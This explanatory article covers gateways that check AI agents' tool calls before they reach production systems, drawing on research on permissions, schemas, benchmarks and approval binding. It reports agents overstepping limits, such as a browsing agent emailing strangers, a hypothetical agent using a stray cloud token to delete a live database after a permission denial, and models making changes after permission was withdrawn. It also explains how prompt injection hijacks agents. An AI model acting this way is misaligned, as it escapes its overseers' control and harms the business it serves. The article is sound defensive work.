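# Checking AI agents' tool calls before they reach production systems

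## What a tool call is, and what can be checked before it runs

An AI agent consists of a language model and the program that runs it, and it carries out tasks by calling tools. A tool is ordinary software, with a name and parameters, that does something such as look up an order, send an email, move money or delete a file. When tools act on production systems (the live databases, mailboxes, payment services and servers that a business runs on), a wrong call has immediate consequences, some of which can't be undone. One defence is a gateway, a component outside the model that every tool call must pass through. It checks each proposed call against a set of rules, then allows it, changes it, holds it for a person to review or denies it. A gateway can work alongside input screening, which scans what the model is about to read, and sandboxes, which limit the files and networks a program can reach.

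### The agent loop

The model itself never touches a production system. It produces text, and a surrounding program, the harness, turns some of that text into action. The cycle runs like this:

1. A user gives the agent a request in ordinary language.
2. The harness sends the model its context: the request, descriptions of the available tools, and the record of earlier calls and their results.
3. The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and a set of arguments, the values for that tool's declared parameters.
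4. The executor, the software with access to the real system, runs the call.
5. The harness adds the result to the context and goes back to step 2, until the model's output says that the task is complete.

The call in step 3 usually takes the form of JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. A refund might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {"order_id": "1042", "amount": 48.00}
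}
```

Those lines are only a proposal, and no money moves until the executor acts on them. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime built around this separation, in which the model proposes actions and the host application authorizes their execution. The point between proposal and execution is a good place for a check because most of the ambiguity of natural language is gone by then, and the order number and amount are exact values. Many agents now discover and call tools on servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, but the loop is the same.

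### Prompt injection and rogue actions

Problems tend to start at step 5, when the result of a call, which may be an email or web page from a stranger, goes into the same context as the user's request. Language models operate directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AgentDojo*. Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker places instructions in material the agent will read, and the model follows them as though they came from the user. The attacker can do this without a password for the systems behind the agent.

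Tool calls can also go wrong without an attacker. In their paper on *Sapien*, a Google system that enforces rules on tool calls, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "rogue action" for any tool call that diverges from the user's intent, whatever the cause. An agent can drift from its goal over a long task, misread a result, or improvise. They cite an "overly persistent" web-browsing agent that nobody had attacked. When it got a "not found" during a search, it scraped the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails.

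A check on a refund's amount works equally well whether the error came from an injected instruction or a misplaced decimal point, so a gateway does not need to distinguish between them. Input screening would miss the decimal error because the input contains no injection to detect. However, a gateway cannot help if an injection makes the agent stop working, because there is no call to deny. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that a hijacked agent could still leak information through the timing or order of permitted calls.

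### Six calls from one support ticket

An invented case makes the rest easier to follow. An employee of an online shop opens a customer's ticket and gives a support agent this task: refund the duplicate $48 charge on order 1042, email the customer a receipt, and delete that order's temporary export (a data file that someone produced while looking into the charge). The agent can issue refunds, send email and run commands on a server. It also reads the ticket, which the customer wrote. Consider six calls that the model might propose:

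- **Call A** refunds $48 on order 1042. This is the correct refund.
- **Call B** refunds $4,800 on order 1042.
- **Call C** refunds $48 on another customer's order.
- **Call D** sends the receipt to an outside address that appears in the ticket.
- **Call E** sends an email to the right customer with another customer's data in the body.
- **Call F** runs a delete command that covers every export on the server.

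An injection could cause any of the five bad calls, but most could also result from ordinary mistakes. If the refund tool takes dollars and the model supplies cents, call A becomes call B. A search that returns two customers' records can lead to C or E, and a file pattern that is slightly too broad is enough to cause F.

### The reference monitor and the confused deputy

Operating-system designers faced a similar problem long before language models, when they had to run untrusted programs on machines with files those programs must not access. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) described a mechanism called the reference monitor. Each time a program refers to data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the reference against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof, invoked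 on every reference, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

He also gave an example of failure on one Honeywell machine. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran in a state that suspended this check, even when it was working on a user's behalf. The operating system itself couldn't count as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

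The requirements apply to a gateway almost unchanged. If the agent can reach the payment service by a second route, the checks on the first route protect very little. If the model, or text the model reads, can alter the rules, the rules are worthless. The requirement of smallness is harder to meet. A few lines of code that compare an amount with a limit are small enough, but a judge model, meaning a second language model used to assess whether a call is acceptable, is not, because nobody can test it completely. A judge model may still be useful, but it is a different sort of safeguard from the one Anderson had in mind.

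Even a sound monitor can approve the wrong action. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at a timesharing company that had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost. The compiler had both its own permissions and the user's, but no way to specify which to use for each file.

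The support agent is in that compiler's position. It holds the shop's credentials, which work for any order, but it is working for one employee on one ticket. The credentials would allow call C. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorizes its use, so that a program cannot name a file it has no right to use. An agent's version might be a handle that refers only to order 1042, so that the agent cannot choose a different order number. Jin and colleagues list the confused deputy among the threats to agent runtimes and address it with context-dependent authorization and user consent.

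### One decision, three questions

The gateway's job can be written as a function:

decide(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, ask or deny

*Tool* and *arguments* come from the proposed call. *State* is what the gateway knows at that moment: who the user is, which calls have already run and what they returned. State is easy to leave out, but it matters a good deal because it can change whether a call is correct. Call A, for example, is right the first time and wrong when repeated unchanged. Tiffany and colleagues give another case, the request to "refund the person who sent me money last week", where nobody can know the correct recipient and amount until the agent has read the transaction history. *Policy* is the set of rules, some fixed before any task is known and some generated for one task from the user's request.

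*Ask* means the gateway holds the call until a person approves it. Designers disagree about how often to use it. *Agentao* includes confirmation for irreversible actions. *Sapien* never escalates a blocked call to the user, because that would shift enforcement onto the user. Instead, it returns the denial to the agent with a reason so that the agent can correct itself. The two approaches are compatible, and Tiffany and colleagues suggest a separate confirmation step, after their checks, for high-stakes actions that are within the task. A gateway that changes a call, for example by reducing a refund to a limit, has in effect denied one call and proposed another, and the new call also needs a decision.

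To reach a decision the gateway has to answer three quite different questions.

A tool call is well formed if the tool exists, the required arguments are present, and each argument has the right type. A call that gives an amount as "forty-eight" fails this check because the amount should be a number.

Permissions and business limits determine whether an agent may make a call at all, whatever its task. Software often enforces only some of them. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a simulated shop and airline. Its tools reject a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile. The baggage allowance depends on membership and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. The allowance rule exists only in a policy document that the model reads and may get wrong. A gateway can enforce such a rule by checking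 the call before it runs.

The gateway can check whether a tool call is appropriate for the user's task. Transferring money is appropriate if the user asked for a refund, but it is theft if the user asked for a summary of an inbox. The call can be identical in both cases, so the gateway also needs information derived from the user's request to distinguish them.

The six calls fare as follows.

| Call | Well formed? | May this agent make it? | Does the task call for it? |
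|---|---|---|---|
| A: $48 on order 1042 | Yes | Yes | Yes, once |
| B: $4,800 on order 1042 | Yes | Not if a refund limit lies below $4,800 | No |
| C: $48 on another customer's order | Yes | Yes, if the agent may refund any order | No |
| D: receipt to an address from the ticket | Yes | Yes, if the agent may email anyone | No |
| E: right recipient, another customer's data | Yes | Yes, if the rules cover only recipients | No |
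| F: delete command covering every export | Yes | Yes, if the agent may delete exports | No |

Schema validation, the first column, catches none of the five bad calls, because all of them are valid JSON with every field filled in as the schema requires. The permission check in the second column catches more when permissions are narrower, but a support agent that handles every customer's orders needs fairly wide ones. Only the check in the third column rejects all five, and it is the hardest to write as code. For C, the gateway can compare two order numbers. For D, it has to establish whose address the task meant, which is easier if it knows the argument's provenance, meaning whether the value came from the user, a trusted database or an outside document. The recipient is a destination argument, one that decides whom or what the call reaches. In E, every destination argument is correct and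 the fault is in a payload argument, the message body, so the gateway would have to judge the content.

### How researchers test such checks

Three benchmarks account for many of the published numbers.

AgentDojo, from Debenedetti and colleagues, tests how agents handle prompt injection. It has four simulated settings (an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking) with 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, and 27 injection tasks, each a goal for the attacker, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing each user task with each injection task in the same setting gave 629 test cases in the first version; Tiffany and colleagues used 949 pairs in 2026. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated mailboxes and accounts to check whether the user's task and the attacker's task were completed. The designers avoided using a language model as the grader because an injection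 that fooled the agent might also fool the grader. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models through all four settings and judged attacks from both the final state and the record of tool calls. *StepGuard* (2026) adds a guard model just before tool execution, which is where a gateway sits.

τ-bench contains no attacker. A language model plays a customer with a problem, and the agent has to solve it with the shop's or airline's tools while keeping to a written policy. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A run succeeds if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's replies include the necessary information. Yao and colleagues also wanted to measure reliability, and defined pass^k as the chance that *k* independent attempts at a task all succeed. With *c* successes in *n* trials, the estimate for one task is

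C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of *n*, and the benchmark averages this over tasks. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials scores 0.75 for k = 1 but only 15/70, about 0.21, for k = 4. For a system that handles refunds all day, the second figure is closer to what the owner cares about. A successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecom setting in which the simulated customer can call tools as well, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes.

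*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Toolathlon, a set of 108 long, realistic tasks across 32 applications and 604 tools, most of them on MCP servers. The tasks take about 20 turns on average, and a script for each one checks the final state of the applications. The requests are deliberately terse, like real ones, so the agent has to work out details from existing records. This makes Toolathlon a hard test for the third question, since a vague request gives the gateway less to compare a call with. Toolathlon defines no attacks, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote 212 of their own, one or two per task.

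The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts in which the attacker's action is executed. *Benign task success* is the share of attack-free tasks that the agent still completes with the checks in place. Neither measure means much without the other. A gateway that denies every call has an attack success rate of zero, but it also prevents the agent from completing any task that needs a tool call.

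The attack success rate also needs careful reading, because it depends on the model's behaviour as well as the gateway's checks. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. A low rate can therefore reflect an incompetent model, or one trained well against injections, rather than effective checks. Tiffany and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker already controls the agent and testing whether the rules allow any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. By this measure, an agent without rules blocks no attacks. This is a much harsher test, so its results are not comparable with ordinary attack success rates.

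Neither measure fully captures rogue actions that occur without an attacker. If the agent made call B because it confused dollars with cents, there was no attack, so the error can only show up as a failed task, and only if the scoring checks the right record. τ-bench would detect the wrong amount in the final database but, as Yao and colleagues point out, would miss an agent that issued the correct refund without first getting the confirmation the policy requires.

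## The route from a proposed call to a production system

After the model proposes call A, the correct $48 refund on order 1042, the call still has to reach the payment service. The route matters as much as the rules, because a check protects the service only if the service receives the same call that the gateway approved and the agent has no other way to reach the service.

### One refund, step by step

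A gateway for the support agent might handle call A like this:

1. It identifies the caller. The harness presents a signed token that names the agent and the employee it is working for. The gateway ignores any claim about identity in the arguments, because the model wrote those.
2. It parses the JSON once and keeps the result as a data structure.
3. It validates that structure against the tool's schema and removes any field that the schema does not declare.
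4. It looks up order 1042 to find out which customer and which charge the number refers to.
5. It applies the rules and decides to allow, ask or deny.
6. It attaches the credential for the payment service, which the agent has never held.
7. It passes the call to the executor, which sends the refund.
8. It logs the call, the decision, the rule behind the decision and the payment service's answer.

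*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source firewall that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. Its client library supports 14 frameworks and modifies the software that an agent uses to communicate with its model. When the model's response contains a tool call, the library pauses the agent and sends the call to a gateway. The gateway extracts all text from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and compares it with 22 patterns for threats such as database injection and paths to sensitive files. It then validates the call against policies written in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the permitted structure of a JSON object. Finally, it allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. AEGIS signs each log record and includes a hash of the previous one, so that later changes to the log can be detected.

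On a local deployment, the whole process added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is very little compared with the second or more that a model usually takes to respond. AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in its developers' own suite and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them database queries with an ordinary "or" condition. The suite consists of known attack types, and Yuan and colleagues accept that new variants could get through. Pattern matching also would not flag call B, since "4800" is not suspicious text. To stop that call, somebody has to write a policy with a refund limit.

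### Where the check can sit

AEGIS intercepts tool calls in the harness. The check could also run in an MCP proxy between the harness and the tool servers, in a network proxy that handles all traffic leaving the agent's machine, or in the tool server itself.

| Position | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hook in the harness | The user's request, the conversation and the proposed call | Anything the agent's code does without going through the hook |
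| MCP proxy | The tool name, arguments and result of every MCP call, from all agents | The user's request, unless the harness forwards it; tools that do not use MCP |
| Network exit proxy | Every outgoing connection, including those a script opens | The reason for a request; its contents, if the proxy cannot decrypt them; local actions such as deleting a file |
| Tool server | The real order, account or file, and its state at that moment | The conversation; every other tool |

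For call C, the refund on another customer's order, a hook in the harness has access to the employee's request, which concerns order 1042. An MCP proxy receives a valid refund call for some order, and the harness has to supply the order number for the task. At an exit proxy, the call probably appears as an encrypted connection to the payment service that looks just like call A. The tool server has access to who owns the order and whether the shop has already refunded it, but not to which ticket the agent is working on.

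*Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that sits lower down, at the input and output layer of the host machine, where it handles every event in both directions and requires no change to the agent. However, such a monitor can only approximate where a piece of data came from, and nobody can specify the user's intent for it in advance. If it must allow or block each event, it will either block legitimate work or let some attacks through.

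The support agent needs checks in more than one place. The harness, or something close to it, should compare the call with the employee's request, and the tool server should do the last check on the order's state.

### Eight properties of a sound check

Splitting the work in this way does not have to weaken it. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, defines eight "invariants", properties that should hold for every call wherever the checks run. In plain terms they are:

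1. Descriptions grant no authority. A tool's description or a retrieved document cannot give an agent a permission.
2. Approval does not replace permission. If the agent has no grant (a recorded permission) for a call, a person's "yes" does not make the call valid.
3. The trusted system works out which resource a call will touch, and hints from the caller cannot override it.
4. A grant belongs to one identified caller, and no other caller can use it.
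5. A grant covers particular operations on particular resources, until it expires or its issuer revokes it.
6. When an agent explicitly moves managed data, the system checks both the source and the target.
7. Every refusal leaves a record tied to that attempt.
8. Protocol messages and approvals count only in their proper context, and a one-time approval works once.

Liu built these checks twice, first as a single runtime that keeps all grants and tasks in memory, then as a gateway and a tool server that divide the work. A script ran 18 attacks and 25 legitimate workflows against both. All 18 attacks succeeded with no execution checks, and 11 succeeded with common connection controls and an operator who accepted every prompt. When the operator declined every high-risk prompt, 3 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 14 of the 25 workflows. Both full versions stopped all 18 attacks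 and completed all 25 workflows.

A perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Liu designed the attacks around the same eight properties. The ablations are more informative. Liu removed one check at a time from copies of the single runtime, giving 16 variants. Removing the check that matches a call to a grant let six more attacks succeed, and eight other removals each let one or two through. The remaining seven removals didn't change the attack count, but for six of them a separate, targeted test exposed a gap, such as a write that ran without its required approval. The seventh affected only the log.

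Liu also tried live models on 24 AgentDojo tasks. Without checks, a DeepSeek model achieved the attacker's goal in four sessions. With checks, it attempted such calls again, and the split version blocked all seven attempts while the single runtime blocked all three. A GPT model never attempted the attacker's goal, so its runs did not test blocking, but they did show that checks can stop an agent from completing the user's task. In 13 cases across both models, the agent completed the task without checks but failed in the matched session with them.

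One reason is that Liu took the grants for changing anything from the benchmark's reference solutions, so the agent had to make the same changes with the same checked values. A real company has no reference solutions, and its rules will be looser or wrong in places. Both versions also let an agent read a secret and then send it as an ordinary argument to a permitted destination, which is the same weakness as in call E.

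### The only route, and the only keys

These tests rely on Anderson's second requirement, that every call goes through the gateway. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) points out that meeting it takes isolation as well as a gateway. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) classes the absence of other routes, and exclusive control of the necessary credentials, as "deployment assumptions". Whoever sets up the agent has to make them true, because a vendor can't ship them in the gateway software.

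Suppose the support agent tries to delete the temporary export and gets "permission denied". It looks for another way to finish the job and finds an access token for the shop's cloud provider in an old script. It then runs a command that uses the token to delete a storage volume containing the shop's live database.

A gateway that covers only the refund, email and export tools would not have been on the command's path. If it also covers the command tool, the command did pass through it, but the gateway would have had to determine what the command was going to do. If the command only starts a script that the agent wrote two steps earlier, the deletion doesn't appear in the arguments. An exit proxy might have helped, because this task gives the agent no reason to contact the cloud provider, but the simplest protection would have been for the token not to work.

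That is the argument for giving credentials only to the gateway on the agent's side. *CapSeal* (2026) describes a broker that keeps the secrets and uses them itself, through restricted web and remote-login operations, so the agent's runtime never receives them. This alone would not have saved the database, because the token in the old script was still valid. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) addresses this with a design in which every path that can change the infrastructure accepts only the broker's credentials, so a stray token cannot be used to change it.

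Moving all access behind the gateway is tedious, because somebody has to find and revoke old tokens, and developers who are used to personal keys need another way in. The gateway also becomes an attractive target. It is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense if it attaches the shop's payment credential to any refund without checking whose task the refund belongs to. Credentials should therefore still be narrow, so that a token for managing exports cannot be used to delete a database, whoever holds it.

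### Hiding tools the agent may not use

A gateway can also control which tools the model sees before it proposes a call. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) tested this with an MCP proxy that reads an agent's role from a signed token and lists only the tools the role permits. The proxy checks again when a call arrives, in case the model names a tool that was not on the list.

The test had 200 adversarial tasks in which the most relevant tool was one the agent was not allowed to use. In one, a user told an analytics agent, "I'm the CFO", and demanded an urgent $5,000 refund. When the three models could see the forbidden tools and had no guidance, they chose one in 48.5%, 66% and 68.5% of tasks. A prompt that listed the permitted tools and forbade all others lowered the rates to 37%, 4% and 11.5% respectively. With the proxy the rate was zero by design, because the forbidden tools were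 not on the list the models chose from.

The high figures need some care because they come from a single-author study with synthetic tasks, one prompt template and three models, two of them small. More importantly, the main experiment forced the model to call a tool every time, so it could not decline. Uppala ran a separate test in which models could choose whether to call a tool, using 100 requests that the permitted tools could not satisfy. Given the prompt with the list, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99% of cases, although it had chosen a forbidden tool in 11.5% of tasks under the same kind of prompt when forced to call one. Qwen 2.5 7B made no call in 35% of cases with the prompt and 86% with the proxy, so hiding the tools made a real difference for the weaker model.

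Hiding tools is useful whatever the exact rates, because a correctly configured proxy prevents a forbidden call, while an instruction in a prompt only makes it less likely, by an amount that varies a lot between models. But the proxy can only hide whole tools, so it can't block calls B and C without removing the refund tool, which the support agent needs.

The gateways that companies actually deploy differ in how they present tools, and this affects security too. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GATEWAYBENCH*, compared seven, including Amazon's AgentCore and the open-source LiteLLM. Four are "flattened", meaning that the model sees every tool from every server in one list. The other three are "hierarchical" and give the model a few tools for finding the rest. The benchmark does not test argument checks. It measures how often agents complete ordinary tasks and how often indirect attacks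 succeed, meaning attacks that arrive through the tools or their results instead of the user's prompt. The means for the two types, with no extra tools added, were:

| Harness and model | Tasks completed, flattened | Tasks completed, hierarchical | Indirect attacks succeeding, flattened | Indirect attacks succeeding, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.1 | 75.3% | 47.5% | 60.5% | 19.6% |
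| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 85.1% | 47.2% | 30.9% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 71.8% | 42.5% | 15.6% |

The top row makes the hierarchical gateways look better than they are. With Enkrypt's hierarchical gateway, the agent completed only 23.3% of ordinary tasks, so the low attack rate there reflects the agent's inability to complete tasks. The GPT-5.4 row is a fairer comparison because the agent was about equally capable with both types of gateway, and the hierarchical ones still cut successful attacks by about a third.

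Nearly all of that advantage was against attacks planted in the tools themselves. The two types did about equally well against attacks in the data that tools return. A malicious support ticket is an attack in returned data, so a hierarchical gateway would do little to prevent call D.

The choice of gateway also affects token use and speed. With 1,500 irrelevant tools added, GPT-5.4 used 233,300 tokens (units of text) per turn behind a flattened gateway and 12,600 behind a hierarchical one. With none added, the flattened gateways were faster, taking 20.8 seconds per task while the hierarchical ones took 30.1. Zheng and colleagues ran each of the main experiments only once, so small differences between individual gateways mean little.

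### When the executed call is not the approved one

Even when a gateway reads a call correctly and applies good rules, the executor may run a different call from the one the gateway approved. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, found that this can happen because components along the route often read the same JSON differently. This is why steps 2 and 3 of the refund's route matter. The gateway should parse the call once, keep only the fields in the approved schema, and hand that structure to the executor. If it forwards the original text, the executor has to interpret it again. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend the same remedy, with a seal that ties the call to its identifier whenever the call crosses a network.

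Calls can change even when no attacker is involved. A shell command may pass through several wrappers and interpreters before it reaches the program that acts on it, and any of them can alter it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) measures this by using the receiving program's parser to compare what the agent wrote with what the program received. This method gave a verdict for 99.98% of 32,259 shell calls from production sessions. Comparing the raw text instead labelled 15 of 35 unchanged pairs as changed.

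The other danger is that something edits the call after approval. The usual remedy is a fingerprint:

fingerprint = H(agent, user, tool, canonical arguments, policy version)

H is a cryptographic hash, a function whose short output changes if any part of its input changes. "Canonical" means the arguments are in a standard form, with a fixed field order and number format, so that the same call always gives the same fingerprint. The gateway signs the fingerprint when it approves the call. The executor recomputes the fingerprint from the call it is about to run, and refuses to run the call if the two fingerprints differ. Without the signature, whoever altered the call could alter the fingerprint to match.

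Many agent products have not consistently tied each approval to one exact effect. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) audits the approval features in agent runtimes and was able to test for this in eight of them. Three passed, one passed partly and four failed. The OpenAI Agents SDK, for example, ties each call identifier to one set of arguments and rejects a resumed run if the arguments differ. The audit covers the features as documented, and a careful developer could build something stricter on top of them.

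*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories, all for flaws since fixed, from the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product ran something the approval did not cover, such as arguments missing from the approval screen or the right command in the wrong directory, even though nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, something changed between approval and execution. For example, a user approved a command that runs a script, and the script's contents changed before it ran. A fingerprint of the command alone would still match, so the gateway has to include the script's contents in the fingerprint.

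### Authorizing again at the moment of action

Sometimes the call stays the same, but circumstances change between its approval and when it is sent. For example, the employee approves the refund at 10:00, a colleague refunds the same charge by hand at 10:05, and the agent sends call A at 10:10. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) tested ways to reduce such failures on the agent's side. One method combines a vulnerable pair of calls, a check followed by a use, into a single tool. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the methods together cut the share of flawed runs from 12% to 8%. That rate is still too high to rely on these methods for payments.

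Two calls can also interfere with each other. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 credits of a limited budget. Two operations check the budget at the same moment, both find 9 credits spent, and both go ahead. Spending reaches 11, which is over the limit, even though each check was correct when it ran. The support agent could exceed a daily refund limit in the same way if it works on several tickets at once. The gateway therefore has to reserve the money as part of the check, or check again in the same indivisible step that records the spending.

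Santos-Grueiro's general answer is commit-time authorization. Its rule is

CTA(x, 𝒞) ≡ there is some J in 𝒞 such that Valid(x, J).

Here *x* is the state of the system at the moment of action together with the exact effect, 𝒞 is the set of available justifications, and *J* is one complete justification. For call A, a valid *J* would have these parts:

- a grant, meaning an approval of this refund that nobody has withdrawn;
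- premises, the facts that the approval relied on, such as a duplicate charge that is still outstanding;
- dependencies, any earlier steps that had to finish first;
- a binding, which ties the approval to $48 on order 1042 and nothing else;
- eligibility, meaning that nobody has cancelled this run of the agent.

All the facts used to justify a call must belong to the same justification. Suppose a manager approves a refund on Monday. On Tuesday the order changes, and the manager approves a refund on the new version but soon withdraws that approval. If a gateway checks separately that an approval is in force and that the order details are current, both checks can pass, because Monday's approval still stands and Tuesday's details are current, even though no approval in force covers the current version of the order.

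Under the similar rule in *Authority at Commit Time* (2026), only the facts the decision depends on have to be current, so an update to an unrelated order does not block the call or force the agent to start again.

Santos-Grueiro's experiments show why the agent can't be the only check on its own tool calls. In three τ-bench tasks, the test withdrew the agent's permission just before its first change to the database. Four of the five models made the unauthorized change in every run. The benchmark's scorer gave all of those runs full marks because it checks only the database's final state.

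In a larger set of tasks, the instructions allowed agents to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. When one of these changed without any signal, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorized action in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When the agents received a notice, the counts fell to 1 and 0. The smaller models, Gemma and Qwen, still completed unauthorized actions in 10 and 15 runs after a notice. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, the notice came too late because Qwen had already sent the final write along with the preparation step.

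The reliable place for this check is inside the service that makes the change, in the same indivisible operation as the change. That is fairly easy if the shop owns the service. If another company owns it, the approval system can issue a reservation, which is a single-use permit for one exact effect, with an expiry time. The service uses up the permit as it makes the change. Withdrawing the original approval doesn't cancel the permit, so its lifetime should be short.

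Many outside services don't accept such a permit. *Matoi* (2026) describes a pilot with GitHub that authorizes each change immediately before sending it but cannot combine that step with GitHub's own commit, so a small gap remains between the two. A shop that uses an ordinary payment provider is probably in the same position, and should at least make the final check as late as possible.

### Failing closed and retrying safely

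Each added check can fail to complete, for example because the order database is down or the reviewer is away. A gateway that fails closed denies the call whenever it cannot complete a required check. The monitor in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) does this when evidence is missing, inconsistent or out of date. AEGIS applies the same principle on a smaller scale by flagging a call as suspicious if its arguments are too large or too deeply nested to scan in full.

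The drawback is that the agent stops whenever the gateway does, and somebody will be tempted to add a bypass. During an outage, an operator could reasonably let an agent look up opening hours, but a refund should wait until the gateway is running again.

Recording why a call failed helps the gateway decide whether to retry it. Santos-Grueiro's system distinguishes missing evidence from evidence that is complete but no longer valid. The gateway can try again in a minute if the approval service did not answer, but repeating the call is pointless if the employee has withdrawn the approval.

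Retries are most dangerous after the call has left the gateway. Suppose the executor sends the $48 refund and gets no reply. The payment service may never have received the request, or it may have paid the customer and lost the connection before replying. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) notes that a timeout can leave the outcome unknown, and the gateway should record it as unknown, not as a failure. If the agent treats it as a failure and tries again, the customer may get $96.

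To prevent a duplicate refund, the executor gives the refund an identifier and reuses it on every attempt, so that the payment service can recognise a repeat. It also checks the outcome of the earlier attempt with the service before retrying. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* assumes that a provider supports both, and *Matoi* likewise requires the system to resolve unknown outcomes before a replay. If the service supports neither, the gateway should hold the retry until a person has checked whether the refund went through.

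The gateway must also prevent an approval from being used twice. In the audit of agent runtimes, five let an approved action run again if the developer restored an earlier state of the run and resumed it, which is an ordinary way to recover from a crash. The approval had no single-use number or expiry date, so it looked unused in the restored state. The gateway should therefore keep its record of used approvals outside the agent's saved state. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), the runtime claims the approval before the first step that has any effect, so a crash halfway through cannot free it for a second use. A crash just after the claim can leave a legitimate refund unpaid, and someone then has to check the payment record, but this is usually better than paying the refund twice.

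Finally, the agent needs to know the outcome. According to *Kairos*, a system can cancel a held action without changing the agent's context, which may still suggest that the action took place. The support agent could then email the customer a receipt for a refund that never happened. An agent that receives a clear refusal can often do something useful instead. In Santos-Grueiro's coding tasks, an owner silently withdrew permission to publish to production, and the protected service refused the agents' requests. In 11 of 12 such runs with the three strongest models, the agent then published to a separate test environment, which the release instructions allowed.

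## Rules fixed in advance: schemas, permissions and business limits

The shop can write many of the gateway's rules before the first support ticket arrives. These rules, which make up a fixed policy, cover the first two of the gateway's three questions: whether a call is well formed and whether this agent may make it at all. They are the most predictable checks available and take the fewest resources to run.

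### Schema validation

A JSON Schema for the refund tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4,8}$"},
    "amount": {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 10000},
    "reason": {"enum": ["duplicate_charge", "returned", "damaged"]}
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
  "additionalProperties": false
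}
```

The order number must have four to eight digits, and the amount must be above zero and no more than 10,000. The reason, if the agent gives one, must come from an enumeration, a closed list of values. The last line rejects any undeclared field, because a tool may still respond to fields that everyone has forgotten, such as a flag left over from testing. A gateway can instead remove undeclared fields and continue, but rejecting the call lets the agent know that it made a mistake.

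*AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends applying the schema twice. First, while the model writes a call, a "strict" setting restricts its output to what fits the schema. Then, just before the tool runs, code checks the call against the schema again and can also test things the setting does not cover, such as whether a start date comes before an end date.

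Calls A to E can all still pass, since even call B's $4,800 is under this maximum. Lowering the maximum to 500 would stop call B, but that limit would apply to everyone who uses the tool, including managers. AWS recommends putting business limits in the gateway so that a company can change them without redeploying its tools.

### A $500 limit in Cedar

Attribute-based rules make a decision depend on attributes of the caller, the tool and the arguments. Cedar is an open-source language for writing them. As AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains, the AgentCore gateway checks each call against a set of Cedar policies. Each policy names a principal (the caller), an action (the tool) and a resource (the gateway), and can add conditions. This one caps refunds at $500:

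```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the shop's gateway>"
) when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "support-agent" &&
  context.input.amount.lessThanOrEqual(decimal("500.00"))
};
```

The role comes from the caller's signed token. The comparison looks clumsy because AgentCore converts a JSON "number" to Cedar's decimal type, which has its own comparison functions.

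A policy can also begin with "forbid". According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the gateway denies a call if any forbid policy matches it. Otherwise, the gateway allows the call if at least one permit policy matches, and denies it by default if none does.

With the $500 rule as its only policy, the gateway allows calls A and C and denies call B. It also denies calls D, E and F, but only because no policy yet permits the email and command tools. The agent needs those tools, so the shop adds a plain permit for each, and all three bad calls then go through. The gateway also allows a repeat of call A.

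Call C passes because the rule cannot check who placed the order. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the only information about a request that a Cedar policy in AgentCore can use is the tool's input parameters and the caller's identity, and a policy's author cannot define new entity types such as "order" or "customer". The shop could issue a separate token for each ticket, containing the order number, and compare that number with the one in the call, but that would already be a rule for one task.

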